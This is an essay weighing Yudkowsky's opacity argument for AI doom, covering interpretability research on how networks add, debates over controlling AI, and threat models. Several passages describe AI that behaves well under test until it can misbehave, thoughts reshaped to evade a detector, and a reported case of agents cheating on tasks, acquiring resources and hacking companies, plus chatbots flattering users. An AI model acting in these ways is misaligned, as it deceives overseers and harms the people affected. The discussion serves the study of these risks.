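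Another reader replied that people do not really design modern AI systems. Gradient descent does most of the designing, without any understanding of intelligence, and it needs an enormous amount of data and computing. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that building something without understanding it is hard and inefficient.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a design would not work if he didn't know that it would. His objection was not that searching for a working design would be expensive, though it is, and companies turned out to be willing to pay for the search. The Montgolfiers are a good counterexample to his rule, because their balloons flew even though they thought smoke provided the lift. They are a poorer guide to safety, since a balloonist who believes in smoke may fly well until something happens that only the right theory would have predicted.

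### Later claims

Critics care about the old essays mainly because Yudkowsky now makes confident claims about the danger of AI. In a 2022 debate with the blogger Scott Alexander, he said that "nothing you do with a loss function and gradient descent" would produce an AI that resembles an evolved human with a childhood. (A loss function measures the error that training reduces.) A reader commenting on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* wrote that Yudkowsky had once told people not to expect intelligence from a superficial likeness to the brain, had missed the revolution in AI, and was now telling them not to expect human-like values for much the same reason.

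A defender objected that the later claim was about alignment, and that Yudkowsky had not been proved wrong about that. The critic knew this, but was complaining that Yudkowsky's published arguments did not support so strong a claim. The defender agreed, and admitted that they had read the 2021 conversations and still did not understand in detail why the approach was doomed.

The early essays argued that a likeness between two things does not show that they share some further property. A difference does not show that they lack it, either, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. By that standard, Yudkowsky needs a reason based on how gradient descent works to rule out human-like values. He offered the beginnings of one, that evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for wiring a brain while gradient descent adjusts a vastly larger number of weights. The critic found this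 too vague to justify Yudkowsky's confidence.

A longer criticism of Yudkowsky's record appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. Its author argued that Yudkowsky had repeatedly made dramatic and overconfident predictions, going back to his early conviction that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone. The author called the examples cherry-picked and later conceded that the post had not shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's achievements, but still believed the pattern was real. One reply was that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who opens up a new field, and that other people had avoided mistakes by saying nothing important.

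Both can be right, because they concern different uses of Yudkowsky's opinion. He noticed before almost anyone else that AI might be dangerous, which is a good reason to take his arguments seriously. But his record on neural networks is a reason to doubt his calibration, which matters when judging whether the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

Yudkowsky's mistakes about neural networks do not show that the true risk is low. When people suggest that he must be wrong about something, he answers that a person building a rocket for the first time will surely make mistakes, but it would be surprising if one of them made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. His own mistakes support this argument a little, because he expected progress to be slower than it was and to require more understanding than it did.

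## What happened when neural networks did learn arithmetic?

Yudkowsky's belief that people must understand a skill before they can build it is easiest to test on a skill everybody understands, such as arithmetic. His November 2007 parable *Artificial Addition* describes people who can add flocks of sheep because they evolved the ability, but don't know how they do it. Neural networks have since learned arithmetic, and researchers have looked inside several of them to find out how.

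The pocket calculators in the parable store a huge table of sums for numbers up to a hundred, which experts typed in by hand. Anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. Many philosophers argue that the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts expect to wait at least a century for a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable "Artificial Addition", most speakers propose ways to build a machine that can add. One wants to store more sums, and another wants the machine to learn them by reading the Web. Others would evolve an adder, wait for addition to emerge, or build a calculator as powerful as the brain. A believer in neural networks says that people can train them without knowing how they work, and promises programs that will add "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do arithmetic". These proposals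 sound foolish to readers who understand addition.

Yudkowsky complained that none of the speakers looked for the missing insight. He compared them to people who shoot blindfolded at a distant target and insist that nobody can prove they will miss. "Until you know your idea will work, it won't," he wrote, a year before he applied the same rule to his own AI designs. One reader replied that a random shot is at least more likely to hit than no shot. Another compared general AI to the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be very unfortunate.

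However, the blindfold is a poor comparison for gradient descent, which is more like an archer who can't see the target but is told after each shot which way to adjust.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten is three, except that the numbers run from 0 to 112 before starting again, so 60 + 70 is 17 instead of 130. The network was a transformer, like the GPT models, but with only one layer.

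The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the others, like a student who had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Neel Nanda worked out from the weights how the network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds by turning the circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, so 113 steps always lead back to the start. On a circle of radius 1, that is the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)).

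To add *b*, turn the circle by the angle *wb*. The turn takes the point (1, 0) to (cos(*wb*), sin(*wb*)), and it takes (0, 1), which is a quarter of the way round, to (−sin(*wb*), cos(*wb*)). The position of *a* is cos(*wa*) times (1, 0) plus sin(*wa*) times (0, 1). After the turn, its horizontal coordinate is therefore cos(*wa*) times cos(*wb*), plus sin(*wa*) times −sin(*wb*). But the point is now at the angle *wa* + *wb*, so its horizontal coordinate is also cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). That gives the formula:

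cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The vertical coordinate works the same way:

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For the sum 60 + 70, with *w* equal to 2π/113, each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 60 is at 191.15 degrees, where the cosine is −0.98 and the sine is −0.19. The number 70 is at 223.01 degrees, where the cosine is −0.73 and the sine is −0.68. The first formula gives 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59, and the second gives 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81. The point (0.59, 0.81) is about 54 degrees round the circle, which is 17 steps.

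The network then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right. With steps of only 3.19 degrees, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 17. The network widens the gap by using five circles at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If the five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 18 about −2.

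The researchers tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from its output made the error much larger, while removing everything else cut the error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with the formulas they believed those neurons computed, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The researchers could also explain the sudden improvement on unseen sums, a kind of change often called emergent. Training steadily pushed all the weights towards zero. The network first memorised its examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through them, it built the circular method, while its test results hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only when the push towards zero removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the circular method did.

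The calculators in the parable never do more than look up sums in their tables. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from memorising to "principled understanding". That phrase may be too grand for a one-layer network, but the network did learn to answer sums it had not been trained on.

Explaining a tiny network with a single task took what Nanda and colleagues called "significant amounts of manual effort". One of those colleagues was Jacob Steinhardt, from the 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result, but the explanation does not fit every network that learns the task. Other researchers changed the training settings and got networks that added by a different method, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

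It is also harder to explain why training produces the circles than how they work. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of how the random starting weights determine which circles a network ends up with. But in October 2026 *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still described the question of why training leads to circles at all as not fully answered. Knowing why training produces a particular mechanism is more or less the kind of understanding Yudkowsky wanted builders to have in advance.

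### How language models add

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. GPT-J, released in 2021, gets 80.5 per cent of sums right when both numbers are below 100. The speaker in the parable who wanted a machine to learn arithmetic from the Web was therefore closer to the truth than Yudkowsky intended. However, that speaker imagined a machine that collected sums, not one that learned a method.

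In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models have a method at all. They studied four, including GPT-J and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama, the parts that affected the answer accounted for 96 per cent of its performance, and it needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of the later layers.

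Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Some responded to even numbers. Each rule made the right answer slightly more likely, and together they were usually enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising and a proper algorithm. They could fit 91 per cent of the most important neurons into their categories of rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

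The researchers checked why a bag of rules can fail. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more rules that applied to them than the problems it got right, but those rules pushed less strongly towards the right answer. The researchers had expected that too few rules might apply to the problems it got wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a much tidier method. They gave GPT-J and two other models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number as a position on a shape like a coiled spring. Distance along the spring gave the number's size, and position around the coil gave information such as its last digit. The full shape combined four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, the middle layers combined the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, and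 the later layers turned this into an answer.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real activity for a number with the position their formula predicted. On their measure of how strongly each pushed the model towards the right answer, the predicted position scored 7.2 and the real activity 8.3. But they did not know exactly how the middle layers combined the two positions. They suspected the layers used the cosine formula above, but could not isolate it, and said that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either.

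These two studies mostly describe the same thing at different levels, although they look contradictory, especially as both included GPT-J. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as a rule of thumb or as a detector for one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. However, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found parts of a model that respond to sums starting with particular digits, which do not fit the circular description. The small network's method also does not simply carry over to larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts, where one might expect clock arithmetic.

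### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" that were easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another.

Given 36 + 59, the model used several methods at once. One estimated the answer by adding about 36 to about 60 to get about 92. Another found only the last digit, using a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. So the model contains a table of sums, like the calculators in the parable, but only for single digits, which many people also memorise at school.

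The researchers checked this by suppressing features in the real model. Suppressing the one for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, whose last digit is the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the feature for 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warned readers not to put too much weight on the exact numbers.

The model used its table of last digits in some unlikely places. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it using the entry for 6 and 9 to predict the year in an academic citation. The citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the volume came out in 1995. The model in effect added 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

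Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the traced routes showed no such procedure. In their explanation, the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process. The model was much like the people in the parable, who can add but can't say how, except that it gave a confident wrong answer. People therefore can't rely on asking a network how it adds.

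Such methods can break down on longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a small language model, Qwen3-4B, adding three ten-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, so at each step it has to estimate the carry from the columns to the right. They found that it seems to hold this estimate as a continuous quantity with a little noise, then round it down. If the exact value is 1.02, the correct carry is 1, but with the noise they measured, the estimate would fall below 1 about a third of the time, making the digit one too low. At 1.5 this would almost never happen. The model's mistakes did cluster where the exact value was just above or below a whole number.

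Simple programs trained on the model's internal activity could often recover the right digit even when the model wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used this to correct the model's answers as it wrote them, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. Supplying the true carry raised it to 96 per cent, so the main problem was the noisy estimate of the carry. Explaining the errors helped, but the model was still not a reliable calculator, and the researchers had not traced the whole computation.

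### Was the believer in neural networks right?

The believer was right that people could build an adding machine without understanding how it adds. Nobody programmed GPT-J to represent numbers in a spring shape, or Claude to add by parallel routes. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the strategies their models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

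These developers already understood arithmetic, unlike the people in the parable, but training requires only correct answers. The people in the parable could have provided plenty because they can add, and the small network needed fewer than four thousand. So Yudkowsky's rule, that an idea won't work until you know it will, fails in the example he invented to illustrate it.

Understanding a task still helps engineers build a system that does it reliably. GPT-J gets about one two-digit sum in five wrong, while a cheap calculator gets none wrong because its designers understood addition well enough to ensure that.

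The believer was wrong to say "ever". Researchers have worked out a good deal about how networks add, although for GPT-J this took about three years from its release, and addition is one of the simplest things it does. The results are also incomplete. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

These researchers had the great advantage of already knowing arithmetic and trigonometry. Nanda could recognise the waves in the weights because mathematicians had worked out long ago how to add angles. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories that people had thought of, and admitted that this could bias their results. Somebody in the parable who opened a trained network might also have noticed the numbers arranged in a circle, and perhaps got the missing insight, but it would have been much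 harder without knowing what to look for.

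## How does opacity serve as a premise in the case for near-certain doom?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He complained that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", the tables of numbers that make up a network. Researchers can draw graphs of a network's attention, he wrote, but these don't help if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" Researchers took about three years to work out how GPT-J adds two-digit numbers, although they already understood arithmetic. Yudkowsky's question is harder and concerns much larger networks.

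Most AI researchers would accept some form of the complaint that neural networks are opaque, though they disagree about how much follows from it. Opacity makes it hard to learn an AI's goals from tests and removes one way of catching a mistake early, but Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom comes mostly from other claims.

### The modern wording

Nine items in *AGI Ruin* are about reading an AI's thoughts or checking its plans, but Yudkowsky did not present them as the main problem. He wrote that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to align a dangerous AI, which means giving it the goals its makers intend, on the "first critical try", since nobody would be left to try again if they failed.

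He also said he was not asking for a proof of safety. He would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people, if it could do something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a deadly one. He thought people were nowhere near managing even that. But he thought safe superintelligence was possible in principle, and guessed that people could build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

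Opacity was the first point in the six-minute TED talk he gave the next year. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told the audience that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. People "nudge" the matrices (by gradient descent) towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". He then asked what would happen if people built something smarter than themselves that they understood so poorly.

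Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the idea a chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted" (*Resources for Chapter 2*, online). Engineers craft a chess program or a bridge by deciding what each part is for, while AI companies grow a neural network by setting up the training and seeing what comes out.

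On the book's website, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares language models with the chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and roughly how changing that number would affect the program's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability, the research that tries to read trained networks, is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They show no calculation for this range, which spans a factor of a hundred.

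Even so, a small fraction is a milder claim than "no idea". Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim in an earlier interview, and a LessWrong reader objected that it was false because researchers had published partial analyses of many networks. Another reader replied that nobody could write by hand the algorithms that a large model has learned. Both readers were right, and the 2025 wording is consistent with both points.

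In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later admitted, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true.

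People who run AI companies accept the premise too. In 2025 Amodei wrote that when an AI system summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses one word over another. He also repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that AI companies still did not know exactly how their newest models think.

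### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spreads the parts of his argument over several works. Put together, the parts that involve opacity run roughly like this:

1. Training selects for behaviour. It strengthens whatever inside the network produces outputs that score well.
2. Nobody can read the goals that result.
3. Good behaviour in tests fits many different goals.
4. The goals are probably not the ones the makers intended.
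5. Nobody will be able to correct the error once the AI is superhuman.

The conclusion also assumes that a superhuman AI would pursue goals fairly consistently and that the wrong goals would be deadly. Yudkowsky defends the second assumption by pointing out that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people in the way, so the AI doesn't need to hate anyone to be deadly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists both assumptions among its five key points. None of the five mentions opacity, though MIRI's conclusion that human extinction is the expected outcome applies to AI built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

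#### Training selects for behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website. A squirrel hides nuts without knowing that food will be scarce in winter, or that eating will help it have offspring. Evolution could in principle have produced a squirrel that wanted descendants and planned how to have them, but that would have taken a much cleverer brain. An instinct to hide nuts was easier for evolution to find and worked well enough. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves the score most easily, whether or not anyone intended it.

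Opacity matters in this argument only because it limits what people can train for. They can score a network's answers but not its goals, because they have no way of finding those goals. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that there is no general method for putting a particular inner property into a network or for checking that it is there.

#### Nobody can read the goals

This step in the argument is the claim that AI is opaque. An obvious way around the problem is to ask the AI to explain itself, but a clever AI with something to hide can choose its answers to mislead. Even an AI with nothing to hide may get the answer wrong, as Claude did when Anthropic's researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59. Many models now write out their reasoning in English before they answer, but Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website that this helps less than people might hope, because the written reasoning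 does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in *AGI Ruin*, that a network's contents are probably too alien for people to understand even if they could see them. The networks that learned to add are some evidence against this, since researchers recognised the circles and rules of thumb they found inside. However, a network that adds has to follow the structure of arithmetic, and nothing similar forces a network's goals into a form that people would recognise.

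#### Good behaviour fits many goals

Suppose people train an AI to be helpful by pressing a thumbs-up button when they like an answer. An AI that wants to help them will do well, and so will one that wants them to press the button. As long as people press the button only when the AI has really helped, they can't tell the two apart by their answers.

Testing rules out some bad goals. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a good goal or a bad one, and that a bad goal would show in one test out of five. An AI with a bad goal would then have a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, of passing ten independent tests. If the AI passes all ten, the odds that its goal is good rise from even to about 9 to 1. But if an AI with a bad goal knows it is being tested and behaves perfectly until it can misbehave without consequences, it is certain to pass, and the odds stay even however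 many tests are run.

Opacity matters most at this step of the argument. If people could read an AI's goal, they would not need the tests to tell the two AIs apart. Without that ability, they have to rely on tests that expose careless AIs but provide almost no evidence about careful ones.

#### The goals are probably wrong

Opacity does not support this claim, just as it did not in 2006. Yudkowsky needs other evidence about what training produces, and he relies heavily on evolution.

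Evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes, and they ended up wanting sweet food, friendship and sex. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition when sugar was scarce, but people are now clever enough to make junk food and contraceptives, and they use both. Yudkowsky also gave a reason in *AGI Ruin* to expect the same of gradient descent. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct a strange goal that produces good behaviour in every training example.

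Pope thinks this comparison is nearly worthless. He argues that what happened to humans has causes specific to biological evolution, which gradient descent doesn't share, so nobody can infer from it what gradient descent will produce. He also thinks that human values are easy for a network to learn and to base its decisions on, so an AI would acquire them well before it could destroy civilisation. Soares had replied to a version of this argument by saying that an AI will certainly work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope answered that he had been talking about caring all along.

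Neural networks themselves provide better evidence. Chatbots learned to flatter their users, sometimes with awful results for people at risk of psychosis. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's first anniversary, describes a summer in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies. These cases show that current training often fails to produce what the makers wanted, but not how often the failure would be fatal. People also know about these cases because the bad behaviour was visible.

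#### Nobody can correct the error

Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't rely on fixing mistakes after something breaks, as they usually do, because they can't train an AI not to kill everyone by letting it try and then lowering its score. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. In his TED talk he compared a conflict with such an AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. He can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

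This depends on how fast AI improves and whether people can still switch it off. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives ten reasons, the first of which is that AGI will probably outperform people by a wide margin immediately or very quickly. If it does, people will have little time to learn from weaker systems. If progress is more gradual, they may see most kinds of failure while they are still survivable, as they did in 2026.

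Opacity adds to the danger because people who can only watch an AI's behaviour have to wait until it acts to discover a bad goal. If they could read its goals, they might find the bad one while the system was still weak and stop before making it stronger.

### Does ignorance lead to doom?

Many critics object that if nobody knows what goes on inside an AI, nobody knows that it will kill everyone either. They say ignorance should lead to uncertainty, perhaps to something like a 50 per cent chance of doom, but Yudkowsky is much more confident than that.

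He could reply that ignorance can often justify near-certainty about a bad result. Someone who knows only that one lottery ticket in a million wins should be almost sure that their own ticket will lose. Similarly, if only a tiny share of possible goals are safe for people, and nobody can steer an AI towards them, a safe outcome would take extraordinary luck.

The lottery comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that not knowing means even odds. But a lottery player knows that very few tickets win and that the draw is random. Opacity can't show that safe goals are just as rare. Training also isn't a random draw, because it favours goals that lead to behaviour people like, at least while they are watching, and it starts from an enormous amount of human writing. This might make safe goals much more likely, or it might only produce goals that look safe.

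The comparison with Stockfish has a similar gap. People can predict that Stockfish will win because they know exactly what its goal is and have seen it win many times, but they don't know the goal of an opaque AI. The comparison supports the claim that people would lose a fight with a superhuman AI, but not the claim that there would be a fight.

Suppose the first three steps of the argument are certain. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI's goals are dangerously wrong, and an 80 per cent chance that people then fail to correct them in time, the chance of disaster is 64 per cent. This would be a terrible risk, but disaster would be far from certain. For the chance to reach 95 per cent, each of the last two steps would have to be about 97.5 per cent likely.

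Yudkowsky also made a more modest argument in the TED talk. He told the audience that they didn't have to accept his exact predictions to worry. They only had to expect that things would not go well on the first critical try, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would differ from the weaker ones before it. Opacity supports this argument quite strongly, since people who don't know why a method worked on one system will struggle to predict whether it will work on a very different one. This is a reason to think the risk is serious, which is all he asked the audience to believe at that point, but it does not establish his later claim that "we are all going to die."

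### Developers can change every weight

In their 2023 essay "AI Is Easy to Control", Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They argued that AIs are "white boxes" and human brains are "black boxes". Parents have to shape a child from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and the child may do the opposite just to be rebellious. AI developers can see every weight and calculate how to change each one to get the behaviour they want. They can also reset an AI's memory and run the same experiment again, which no psychologist can do with a person.

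Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, quoted the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). In one passage, Pope and Belrose responded to the fear of hidden goals by arguing that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would make it less likely to do so in future, because the parts of the network that plotted could be doing something useful instead.

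Plotting that did nothing for the score would tend to disappear, much as the small network that learned to add modulo 113 dropped its memorised answers once the circular method could replace them.

But plotting might improve an AI's training score. Suppose an AI behaves well in training because it has worked out that bad behaviour would lead people to change it. Its good behaviour then depends on the plotting, so a small change to the weights that produce the plotting would make the score worse. Gradient descent changes weights only in directions that improve the score, so it would leave these weights alone unless it could easily reach a simpler way to produce the same behaviour.

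In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed with Pope and Belrose that thoughts that don't improve the score are harder to keep under gradient descent than under evolution. But he didn't think anyone understood training well enough to rule out a model that behaves well only while people are training or testing it.

After skimming the essay, Soares replied that there was a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. This is true, but Pope responded that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope argued that an optimiser with access to every weight controls a system better than one that can only offer rewards from outside, even if the person using the optimiser doesn't understand how the system works.

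Byrnes was tired of the argument and wished everyone would stop using the words "white box" and "black box". He thought both sides could agree on two facts. If a language model says "apple" where "banana" would also have made sense, explaining why might take decades, while aeroplane designers could usually explain a plane's odd behaviour fairly quickly. Anyone who trains a language model can also look at every weight and adjust them all by gradient descent, which nobody can do to a brain, even a mouse's. He didn't think either fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

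That seems right, and Pope's reply shows where the real disagreement is. People can improve a system without understanding it, but an optimiser needs a score, and the score reflects only what people can judge. Developers can push an AI towards any behaviour they can recognise, in any situation they can set up. They can't directly push it towards good behaviour in situations they can't reproduce, or towards good answers when they can't tell them from answers that only look good.

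The objection is therefore much stronger for AIs roughly as capable as people than for AIs far beyond them. Marks was also very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about much smarter systems that developers had aligned in a laboratory and then released into a world where their actions were hard to monitor.

Pope and Belrose answered that each generation of controllable AIs could help people control the next, and that this could continue up to very high levels of ability. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, wrote under Byrnes's post that this works if people can be sure at every stage that the new AIs share the intended goals. It might not work if people can only make sure that the new AIs are unable to do anything disastrous while they work, because every AI smarter than a person could be waiting until its tasks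 were too difficult for people to check.

Opacity matters here because the method depends on knowing the goals of each generation. Greenblatt thought that AIs with human abilities, run very fast and in huge numbers, would pose about a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if things continued as they were.

### People are opaque too

People trust one another without examining each other's brains. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a related point in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the book's website, writing that even your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain. It might likewise be possible to know an AI well enough to trust it without looking inside it.

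But a mother has known her child for years and has the same kind of brain. Pope and Belrose were struck by how well rewards and role models work on children, most of whom absorb their culture's values. Byrnes gave most of the credit to innate drives that make children want to fit in. He thought praising parents for producing kind adults was almost as absurd as praising them for producing adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, good results with children are weak evidence about an AI without those drives.

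Language models learn from human writing, so they are not wholly alien, and they can predict how a decent person would answer a question. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that words are only the surface of human thought, and that a system trained to produce them need not share the thinking underneath. It could still share some of it, and neither side can settle the question by looking inside the model.

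People also have roughly equal abilities, so others can resist those who turn out to be untrustworthy, and most of them can do only limited damage. Institutions such as courts and auditors exist partly because nobody can read minds. The comparison with humans is reassuring about an AI that people could still stop, but much less so about one they couldn't, because they would have to judge its character correctly in advance.

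### Would reading the goals be enough?

Yudkowsky doubts that interpretability would save anyone by itself. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that knowing a medium-strength AI is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a strong AI that isn't planning to. If one company refused to run its AI, he expected a less careful one to build something similar within a couple of years.

He also warned against using an interpretability tool in training. Suppose researchers build a detector for hostile thoughts and lower the AI's score whenever the detector goes off. Gradient descent can raise the score by making the thoughts less hostile or by changing them into a form that the detector misses. The detector stays silent in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell them apart. Behavioural tests have the same problem. A tool that works when researchers only use it to observe the AI may therefore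 stop working when they train against it.

Sometimes, though, reading a model's internals does lead to a repair. In 2024 the research lab Transluce demonstrated a tool for finding out what the parts of a small version of Meta's Llama respond to. When the researchers asked the model which was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, it chose 9.11. Some of the most active parts had to do with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

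Yudkowsky strongly praised the work. He had never before seen anyone find a harmful influence inside a language model's thinking and remove it. But he pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance and could check their result against it. Someone who removed a bad goal from a superhuman AI would have to judge, without a known answer to check against, whether what was left was any better.

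Soares also expected people to learn enough about networks to make them much more capable before they learned enough to align them, because they would see where the design was wasteful. By the time they could align networks, he thought, somebody would have used that knowledge to build something dangerous.

If these arguments are right, opacity can't be the main reason for near-certainty, because removing it would leave people in almost as much danger. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that the book's core arguments don't depend on whether people could ever understand intelligence. Byrnes's pessimism didn't rely on opacity. He thought catastrophe was likely even if somebody discovered an easy way to control AI, because others would not bother to use it or would deliberately build an AI with ambitions of its own.

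Yudkowsky and Soares still think reading networks would help a great deal. About ten years before the book came out, they advised a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. The foundation didn't, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they would give the same advice today.

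## How much of a modern AI model can researchers read?

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody has any idea what goes on inside a neural network, which was only a slight exaggeration. By late 2026 researchers could find many recognisable concepts inside a large language model and could sometimes explain how it reached a particular answer. They still could not certify its goals, which people would need to do according to the argument for near-certain doom.

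Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Finding a concept means identifying the part of the network that becomes active when Texas comes up. Explaining the answer means showing that the model used Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, rather than recalling a similar sentence. Certifying its goals means establishing that it is trying to answer honestly, and would still do so if it could gain by lying and expected nobody to notice.

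In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled a section of *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand". How far researchers fall short of full understanding depends on which of these jobs somebody needs done.

### Finding a concept

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, but in 2023 interpreting them seemed nearly hopeless. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, by its most generous measure. That year Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it did. The most famous example of a neuron with no single clear meaning came from an image model, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of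 cars.

The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and lets the concepts overlap. For example, two neurons could hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The first concept sets the neurons to (1, 0), the second to (−0.5, 0.87) and the third to (−0.5, −0.87). Researchers can check for a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the check gives 1 for the first and −0.5 for the other two, which correctly identifies the first. If all three are present, the neurons' values cancel to (0, 0) and every check gives 0. This works when the concepts seldom occur together, but it makes single neurons react to unrelated things.

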